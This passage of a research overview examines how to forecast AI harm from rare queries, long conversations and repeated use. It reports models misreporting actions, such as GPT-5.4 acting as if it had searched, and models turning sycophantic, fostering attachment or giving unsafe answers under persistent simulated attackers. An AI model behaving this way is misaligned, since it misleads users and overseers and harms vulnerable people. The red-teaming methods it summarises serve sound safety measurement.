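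Small changes in wording had large effects on the chance of a harmful answer. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request, none of them intended to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance of giving one to the worst paraphrase. A test set can therefore cover every topic users will raise and still miss the riskiest queries.

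Angell and colleagues also used the paraphrases to test forecasting. They randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 queries (309 requests with 25 paraphrases each) for evaluation and treated the rest as deployment. If a fraction F of the evaluation queries has an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − F^n. These predictions closely matched the results on the remaining 70%.

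This is good evidence that the low-compute estimates are accurate enough to use, but weak evidence about forecasting at scale. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the random split left paraphrases of nearly every request in both. Angell and colleagues also did not fit a line to the highest scores. Their formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold that no evaluation query exceeds, which is the case Jones and colleagues' method is meant to handle.

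*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a weakness of importance sampling that it calls under-coverage, in which the unsafe version can rarely produce some kind of harmful answer that the original model does give. Most estimates will then omit that kind and come out too low, while an occasional one will include it with an enormous weight and come out far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and periodically shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure.

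Outsiders can't alter the internal activity of a commercial model, so they need a method that uses only its answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present such a method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is one in a thousand. After each step, they generate new prompts similar to those that passed it. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations.

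On those two models, however, Eshra and colleagues measured only excessively long answers, a mild harm that wastes computing power. Their prompts were strings of words generated from random numbers, not written by users. The results varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and they present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

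### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts. For 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With only 44 test prompts, the forecast of worst-query risk was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the error showed no consistent trend with model size.

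The test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, so a change in the mix of queries cannot explain the error. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute it to the small size of the test, which can miss an entire kind of query. They built another experiment to show this effect, in which 0.32% of the queries were unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 queries has a 13% chance of including at least one such attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance. If a test includes no such attack, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to those scores describes only ordinary queries.

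If ordinary queries carry little information about the rare ones, fitting the line better won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its riskiest queries fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

Forecasts from larger tests were often too high instead. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast for 50,000, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five quantities they tried, including the probability of an offensive first word. They suggest that three of the four, including that probability, level off near a maximum while the forecast line keeps rising. Random variation in the ten highest scores also tends to push the forecast up. Jones and colleagues may therefore have found a low share of underestimates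 partly because the method generally forecasts too high. That tendency gives no protection when the test is missing a whole kind of query.

### What stays proportional to volume

If the line in the earlier example with 1,000 test queries holds for all the queries that matter, it also gives an average elicitation probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. The table shows what this implies for deployments of different sizes if the mix of queries stays the same and the model answers each query once.

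| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0001% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 3.2% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 18% | 77% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 42% | over 99.99% |

Worst-query risk follows an S-shaped curve as the number of queries grows. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies it by a thousand, but going from 100,000 to a million only slightly more than doubles it. Each additional query adds less to aggregate risk than the one before. The expected number of harmful outputs is exactly proportional to the number of queries. The expected number of queries above any given threshold is also proportional, because behaviour frequency, the share of queries above that threshold, does not depend on the total number of queries.

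Multiplying the average elicitation probability by the number of queries therefore still gives the right count of harmful answers. The risk from the worst query matters more if users share queries that work, because copying these queries changes the mix on which the calculation depends.

The average can be hard to measure even when harm grows in proportion to exposure. In the example, the riskiest 0.1% of queries account for about 95% of the expected harmful outputs. A test of 1,000 queries contains one of these on average, and probably none of the very worst, so the measured average will usually be too low. Multiplying it by a large deployment's volume will then understate the harm, and the growth in failures after release will look like a rising failure rate even though the rate is constant.

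A developer can check whether the mix of queries stays the same. Before OpenAI releases a model, Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with its predecessor and have the new model write the next reply. They then count various kinds of misbehaviour and compare the rates with those after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The change from the older conversations to the newer ones would not, on its own, have put any forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

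The assumption that the mix stays the same holds fairly well for ordinary chat over a few months. The conversations studied did not include business accounts, software that calls the model directly, or anything with a file attached. Williams and colleagues also warn against relying on old conversations when a new model has abilities its predecessor lacked, because users will ask for things that don't appear in those conversations.

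## Long conversations and failure rates that rise with length

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a question that gets a safe answer at the start can get an unsafe one fifty messages later. *History dependence* means the probability of a harmful output depends on what came earlier in the conversation. The calculations for repeated attempts and rare failures left out this dependence because they treated every query as the start of a new conversation.

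### The arithmetic of a rising rate

If each turn (one user message and the reply to it) has a constant 2% chance of an unsafe reply, twenty turns produce 0.4 unsafe replies on average.

Suppose instead, purely as an illustration, that the probability of an unsafe reply at turn t is 2% × t, so it is 2% at the first turn and 20% at the tenth. The expected number of unsafe replies over T turns is then 2% × T(T + 1)/2, which is 1.1 for ten turns and 4.2 for twenty. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of unsafe replies, so if each does the same damage, harm is convex in the length of the conversation. The probability reaches 100% at turn 50, after which each turn adds exactly one unsafe reply and harm grows linearly.

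The chance of at least one unsafe reply, by contrast, is 69% after ten turns and 99% after twenty. This uses the same probabilities and assumes that one failure doesn't affect the next. Each turn up to the seventh adds more to this chance than the one before, and each later turn adds less.

The number of unsafe replies also depends on how users divide their turns among conversations. In the example, twenty turns produce 4.2 unsafe replies in one long conversation, 2.2 in two conversations of ten turns, and 0.4 in twenty conversations of one turn. A developer who tests only first replies would predict 0.4 in all three cases.

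Earlier messages can lower the failure rate as well as raise it. They may reveal a danger that the model would otherwise have missed, and so make its later replies safer. The rate can also rise when earlier messages have no effect on the replies, because users ask for riskier things later on. A developer could then measure the rate accurately by testing those later messages on their own. If earlier messages do affect the replies, the developer would need to test whole conversations.

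### Tests with a persistent user

The longest conversations in recent tests come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), which tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The paper measures depth by counting messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

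For the short conversations, they generated two alternatives for every message, giving 2,048 paths to depth 11, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
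| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of unsafe replies rises from 4% at the first reply to 51% at the sixth and about 70% at the 51st. The increase is about nine percentage points per reply up to the sixth and about 0.4 points per reply after that. The failure rate therefore rises more slowly as conversations get longer, but as long as it keeps rising, the total number of unsafe replies grows more than proportionally with length.

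The expected number of unsafe replies grows much faster than conversation length only at the beginning. If the rate rose linearly between the three measured points, going from three replies to six would quadruple the expected number, while going from 25 to 50 would raise it from 12 to 28, a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the first-reply rate by 50 gives an estimate of only two unsafe replies. For long conversations of this kind, a proportional estimate fails mainly because it uses the first-reply rate, and a rate measured at the twentieth or thirtieth reply would give a fairly good estimate.

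In other tests, too, most of the rise comes early. In *SafeMT* (2025), which covers models that process images as well as text, harmful replies became more common as dialogues got longer, and for many models the rate rose sharply between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measures whether models keep to a user's constraints while developing an idea. When the user applied pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite broke the constraints in 42% of runs at the first turn, 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%. Without pressure, neither model's adherence dropped suddenly.

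The failure rate can also fall after rising. *TAF-MED* (2026) simulates 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, then fell to 53% at the third. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe at the third, although by then the user already had the unsafe advice. First replies were a poor guide to what followed. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (26% against 34%), but 96% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

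### Persistent failures and first failures

A failure rate can climb steeply and then level off without the model's resistance wearing down. Suppose a safe reply has a 15% chance of being followed by an unsafe one, and an unsafe reply has a 7% chance of being followed by a safe one. If 4% of first replies are unsafe, the rate reaches 50% at the sixth reply and 68% at the 51st, close to Salmani and Lewis's averages, even though neither chance changes. More replies are unsafe later on because more conversations have already gone wrong. In that case, a developer who caught the first failure in each conversation could prevent most of the others.

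This simple model doesn't explain why Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline further near the end of their conversations, since its failure rate would stop rising after about twenty replies.

They deliberately kept counting after the first failure. This method suits cases where a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, because every such reply may do further damage. For instructions for building a weapon, as for a leaked database, it is more useful to know when the first failure occurs.

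Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Slow Drift of Support*. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients with mental health problems in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. It also acted as judge, and ended a conversation when the model being tested crossed a boundary. About half of these breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine. When patients followed a script that gradually increased the pressure, 87% of conversations ended in a breach, at turn 9.2 on average. When patients adapted to the model's replies, 88% did, but at turn 4.6 on average.

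If the chance of a first breach were the same at every turn, either total would put the average first breach at about turn 7. Breaches came later than that with scripted patients, which suggests that the risk per turn rose during the conversation. They came earlier with adaptive patients, which suggests that the risk was highest near the start, or that breaches happened quickly with some patients and hardly ever with others. The models were the same in both cases, so the way risk changed over the conversation depended on how the user behaved. The rising risk with scripted patients may be due as much to the mounting pressure in the script as to the length of the conversation.

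### Earlier replies or the latest message

Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies stay in the text that the model processes and make further compliance more likely. Their main evidence is that the model's replies kept getting less safe even as the simulated user's messages became milder. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation. If only the latest message mattered, the model's replies should have become safer.

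As Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, a message that looks harmless by itself can refer back to a harmful request. The number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies also change together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

Anthropic has tested whether its models can recover from bad replies earlier in a conversation. It took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models continue them. According to Anthropic, a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. To measure the effect of the bad replies, Anthropic would also have had to run the same conversations with good replies in their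 place.

A study of models' internal activity suggests a larger role for the latest message. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a pattern of activity in three open-weight models that indicates how closely a model is keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant. By this measure, in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that role when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Models that had moved further away were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

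The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. Part of the fit may reflect the difference between coding and therapy, since a message usually reveals which kind of conversation it belongs to. Earlier replies can also affect the model by changing what the user writes. Someone who has received ten sympathetic replies may disclose things they would never have put in a first message, and a test that sends only typical first messages will not include those disclosures.

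Forgetting is a less likely explanation, at least in short conversations. The models in *Models Recall What They Violate* could still state the user's constraints correctly after every turn, including the turns when they broke them.

A run of bad replies also does not prove that one caused the next. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test for chatbot behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, continued 270 conversations for three more turns with a simulated user. When the first reply broke one of the test's rules, at least one later reply broke the same rule in 82% of cases, compared with 46% when the first reply had followed it. The first failure may have led to the later ones, but some opening questions may also make the same fault likely at every turn. The violation rate stayed near 68% at each later turn in cases that began with a violation, while in the other cases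 it rose from 26% at the second turn to 32% at the fourth.

### Ordinary conversations and newer models

Most of these tests use simulated users who press for something harmful. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, taken from a public collection. They kept the users' messages and ChatGPT's earlier replies unchanged and had each model write its own reply at every turn. The table shows the share of rule checks that some of the models failed on opening messages and in these longer conversations.

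| Model | Opening message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 38% |

Some increase would be expected even if earlier turns didn't affect later replies, because a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule, and longer conversations contain more replies. The two sets also contain different questions, and Huang and colleagues chose the longer conversations because ChatGPT's first violation came after the opening turn. But these differences are the same for every model, so they don't explain why the rate doubled for Claude Opus 4.6 and fell slightly for GPT-4o. The rules cover behaviors that earlier research links to risk, such as flattery and pretending to have human experiences, so breaking one doesn't prove that a user was harmed.

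*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found even more of the failures late in the conversation. Only 6% of the failures its judge cited were in the first of five replies, and about 60% were in the last two. An even spread would give 20% and 40%. However, the judge quoted the clearest example in each conversation, so a fault that began early and became more obvious would count as late. *FIGS* also reports that failures become more serious as a conversation continues. Rising severity would make harm grow faster than in proportion to the conversation's length, even if the failure rate stayed the same. A change in the user's beliefs that makes later replies more damaging could have the same effect.

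Safety doesn't always decline over a long conversation. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) compared three small open-weight models with versions whose internal activity they had altered to produce harmful traits, such as playing down a user's distress. They ran 112 conversations of 20 turns and had another model score each reply from 1 to 5. The unmodified models' scores stayed high throughout, while the altered models' scores dropped after the second turn. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 4.3 in a separate test with single messages and 4.1 over the conversations. An altered version that still wrote coherently averaged 3.8 on single messages and 3.0 over the conversations.

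Twenty turns therefore did not make an ordinary model unsafe, but they did worsen the replies of a model that already had harmful tendencies. Chia and colleagues made each "turn" from one sentence of a longer message written by a real person, so their users never reacted to a reply, pushed back or repeated a request. In addition, 50 of the 112 conversations involved no crisis. The result is good evidence that more text does not by itself degrade safety, but weaker evidence about what happens when a user argues with a model for an hour.

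The steep declines in Salmani and Lewis's experiment are a poor basis for estimating failures across all long conversations, because they come from three fairly small models, two requests, one classifier and users who never gave up. Another classifier might judge partial refusals or medical information differently, and the hostile tone of earlier messages could influence a classifier that sees the whole conversation.

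### What developers have said and changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gives the example of a model that correctly refers a suicidal user to a hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no failure rates by conversation length, but its statement supports the laboratory results on their weakest point, which is whether they apply to real use of a leading chatbot.

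OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October 2025, OpenAI had begun moving such conversations to safer models and had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also tested its updated GPT-5 on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that the model remained over 95% reliable. In early 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

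OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect an ambiguous request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. In long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the first figure is a relative increase, the model had previously responded safely in at most two-thirds of those cases. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after, so it's unclear how often the model still responds unsafely.

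Anthropic reports results for suicide and self-harm from both single-message tests and longer scenarios. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios, compared with 97.2% and 56% for Opus 4.1. The two tests use different situations and criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure decline over a conversation. But the models differ by only 1.4 points on single messages and by 30 points in the longer scenarios, so a developer who ran only the first test would have missed most of the improvement. Anthropic describes the more recent Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns as in line with that of Opus 4.8, though its replies are sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable when the aim is to reduce harm.

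Developers can also limit the length of a conversation. Anthropic has let some Claude models end a chat when a user persists with harmful requests after repeated refusals, but instructs them not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk. In the illustrative example, ending a conversation after ten turns instead of twenty reduces the expected number of unsafe replies from 4.2 to 1.1. If the user then starts another ten-turn conversation, the total is 2.2, about half the number expected in a single twenty-turn conversation.

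Starting a new conversation removes the model's earlier concessions, but also any warning signs in the user's earlier messages. To keep the warning signs, OpenAI has ChatGPT carry short factual notes into later conversations in rare, high-risk cases. With this and its other changes, safe responses in tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

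## What trials show about repeated use by the same person

A chatbot that gives the same kind of reply every day may affect its user differently on the thirtieth day than on the first. Researchers can't study this with simulated users, which have no friendships or moods that could change, so they have begun to follow real people for weeks or months.

These studies involve two kinds of dose. *Intensity* is how strongly a model shows some trait, such as warmth, and *frequency* is how often a person uses the model. The two have no common unit. Nobody knows how many conversations with a mildly flattering model equal one with a very flattering model, so a curve for intensity can't be used to predict the effect of frequency. In the formula N × p × h, frequency changes N, while intensity changes p and h.

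### A peak at moderate warmth

The most detailed evidence on intensity comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, describing feelings or taking a personal interest. They used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Their ratings of the model's relationship-seeking rose linearly with the setting, and the replies stayed coherent. So if attachment follows a curve across the same settings, uneven steps in warmth are unlikely to explain it.

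Kirk and colleagues then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings for four weeks. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, half of them about their emotional and personal lives and half about UK policy. About 90% stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

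| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points | Shape across the five settings |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | +7.4 | Peak at 0.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Peak at 0.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Peak at 0.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Peak at 0.5 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 | Straight line |

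Participants found warm models no more helpful than cold ones. At the end of the trial, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44% did. The goodbye rate was highest at moderate warmth but rose again at the coldest setting, so two measures of attachment from the same people can vary differently with warmth.

The trial is good evidence that more warmth does not always mean more attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to settings and several outcomes peaked at the same one. The location of the peak is less certain, because the trial used only five settings, one model and one way of making it warmer. The highest value was at 0.5, but with so few settings the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at 0.28 on their scale. From there, a little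 more warmth would probably increase attachment and a lot more might reduce it. A straight line drawn through the results at 0 and 0.5 would overestimate attachment at 1.

### Habituation

In the first session, participants rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points per session because of habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. Ratings of cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, which contributed slightly more to the change. Multiplying the first-session advantage by 20 would overstate the total advantage over the month's 20 sessions by nearly half.

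However, a user can become more dependent on something they enjoy less, so appeal is not a measure of harm. Participants' sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people want something more but like it less. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Because the question was then about a bigger loss, the rise is weak evidence that each session makes people more attached.

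Participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, especially if it was warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their three-week trial of 1,364 people, some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and the rest were in a group without AI. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral models, with a faster increase for the sycophantic one, even though no model remembered earlier conversations. Mood after the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly. Whether people habituate therefore depends on the outcome measured, and perhaps on the model and topic.

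In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who used the sycophantic model were more inclined to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family, than people who used the neutral model. This difference appeared early and then levelled off, which suggests a concave curve in which the first few conversations matter most.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it changed more with repetition than with whether the model had personal information about them. Likewise, giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But in each trial, everyone who used a model followed the same schedule, so it is hard to separate the effect of another session from the effects of time passing and of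 answering the same questions repeatedly.

### Number needed to harm

An average can hide a minority who become dependent. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted separate trends for each participant in how much that person liked the model and how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

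To compare groups, they used the *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with warm models than with cold ones, a difference in risk of 4.3 percentage points. Based on the reported odds ratio, about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with cold ones. The difference between emotional and political conversations was also one person in 23. Comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm model to those who discussed politics with a cold one, the difference was one person in 11, or about 9 points.

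The effect of combining warmth and emotional conversation is about what one would expect if neither made the other worse. Kirk and colleagues write that the effect strengthens considerably when the two are combined, but adding the two separate differences gives 8.7 points, or a number needed to harm of 11.5.

A number needed to harm of 23 doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent. About a fifth of the people who used cold models also showed the pattern, and the trial had no group that never used a chatbot. The classification depends only on whether each trend rose or fell, so someone whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone whose sadness rose by 40. The jump in sadness in the final week probably also put more people in this category.

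If a million people switched from a cold model to a warm one, a number needed to harm of 23 would imply about 43,000 additional cases. This linear estimate is reasonable if those people resemble the participants and use the model as often and for the same length of time. But the number compares only two doses, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if they had half as many conversations or the model were half as warm.

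### One session compared with a month

A separate group of 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had only one session with the model and answered further questions about a month later. In this group, the difference between warm and cold models in people's interest in future AI companionship was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 5.8 points after four weeks of use. For belief that AI is conscious, the difference was 0.9 points in the one-session group and 4.9 points after four weeks of use.

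These results fit a straight line as well as they fit a threshold, where one session does nothing and twenty have a clear effect. If the effect were proportional to the number of sessions, one session would produce a twentieth of the monthly effect, or about 0.3 points for companionship and 0.2 for consciousness. The study was far too small to detect differences of that size.

Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People who had one session answered a month after it, whereas the others answered right after their last one. The odds of saying goodbye to the model were twice as high among people who had a month of sessions as among those who had one (roughly 44% compared with 28%), but this difference does not prove that repetition caused more attachment.

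A single conversation can have a large immediate effect. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a stranger. It is unclear how long this preference lasts. If it fades within days, the interval between conversations could matter as much as their number.

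### Heavy users and the case for a threshold

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned text or one of two voices, and personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, but participants decided how long to talk. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes. Individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, with most people near the low end.

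People who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The analysis adjusted for earlier scores on the same measures, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT caused the differences. For example, losing a friend in the second week could make someone lonelier and lead them to spend more time with a chatbot. For dependence and problematic use, the earlier scores came from the end of the first week, so the analysis would miss any harm that appeared before then.

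The trial by Fang and colleagues also can't show whether harm is proportional to use, because its main model assumes a straight-line relationship between daily minutes of use and each outcome. They report that the voice versions had some advantages over text that disappeared with heavy use. But they fitted a separate straight line to each version, and straight lines with different slopes eventually cross, so this finding isn't evidence of a curve.

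Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, divided the same participants into ten equal groups by how long they had used ChatGPT. The groups with the heaviest use had statistically significant decreases in socializing and increases in dependence and problematic use, which could indicate a threshold.

A linear relationship between minutes and harm could also produce this result. The ten groups contain equal numbers of people, but the differences in minutes between them are not equal. If people in the middle groups average five minutes a day, those in the top group average 15, and harm is exactly proportional to minutes, then the top group has three times as much harm as the middle groups. With only about 98 people in each group, the harm might be statistically significant in the top group and undetectable in the others. A graph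 of harm against group number would bend upwards even though harm per minute was constant. The participants may also be unrepresentative, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the study completed it.

Time spent is also an incomplete measure of dose, because the effect can depend on what people discuss. Shi and colleagues used data from this trial to compare the randomly assigned topics. Over a month of daily conversations, the share of all participants who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). Interest in AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics.

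Frequency and session length may have different effects too. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 survey of young adults, people who considered themselves dependent on chatbots differed from others in how often they used them and how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length. Some laws on companion chatbots treat long sessions as a warning sign. If the survey is right, a limit on session length could miss someone who opens the app forty times a day for two minutes at a time.

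### A trial that assigned the amount of use

To find out whether using AI causes loneliness, researchers need to control how much people use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. All the participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks rather than companionship.

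Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

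This is better evidence of causation than Fang and colleagues' results, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away from AI, and 86% of them completed the final survey. In the one-day group, the bonus was about $6 and 74% completed the survey. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference in dropout.

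A trial that compares two amounts of use can't show the shape of the curve, because a straight line fits any two points. But comparing light and heavy users gives a hint. If loneliness were proportional to daily use, stopping would reduce it eight times as much for someone who used ChatGPT for two hours a day as for someone who used it for 15 minutes. The trial found no relationship between people's self-reported daily use and how much their loneliness fell.

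This would make sense if the first few minutes of daily use did most of the harm, or if having AI available mattered more than the time spent with it. During the break, some participants asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, so a one-minute question to a chatbot could replace a half-hour phone call. However, people are often bad at estimating how long they use an app, which could hide a real relationship between time spent and harm.

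People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from the break. Harm that builds up over months or years would produce this result, but so would other differences between early adopters and newer users. The gap between the two groups in daily social interactions widened over the 14 days, so a trial of only a few days would probably have found a smaller effect.

### Signs of acceleration

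Harm can keep growing with repeated use without growing faster. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had emotional conversations relied on the model more than those who discussed politics. The difference was 7.2 points after the first week (five sessions) and 10.1 after the fourth (20 sessions), which suggests that its growth slowed.

As with failure rates that rise during a conversation, the total harm may still be convex if it depends on how long a raised level lasts. The difference in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. If each additional point led people to share one more private detail per week, and the difference grew steadily, they would share about 10 additional details over two weeks and 27 over four, so doubling the time would multiply the total by 2.7.

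Another possible cause of acceleration is that use leads to more use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and to use them for companionship and share personal information. Zhang and colleagues describe these patterns as reinforcing one another. But someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average at the start was, other things being equal, only 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Heavy use tended to persist, with no sign in this figure that heavy users were moving further from the average.

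Initial use had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. It had a small indirect link through continued use, which was associated with less time spent with other people. Because the second survey measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, low well-being could have led to heavier use. The analysis also assumed straight-line relationships, so it couldn't have detected a curve.

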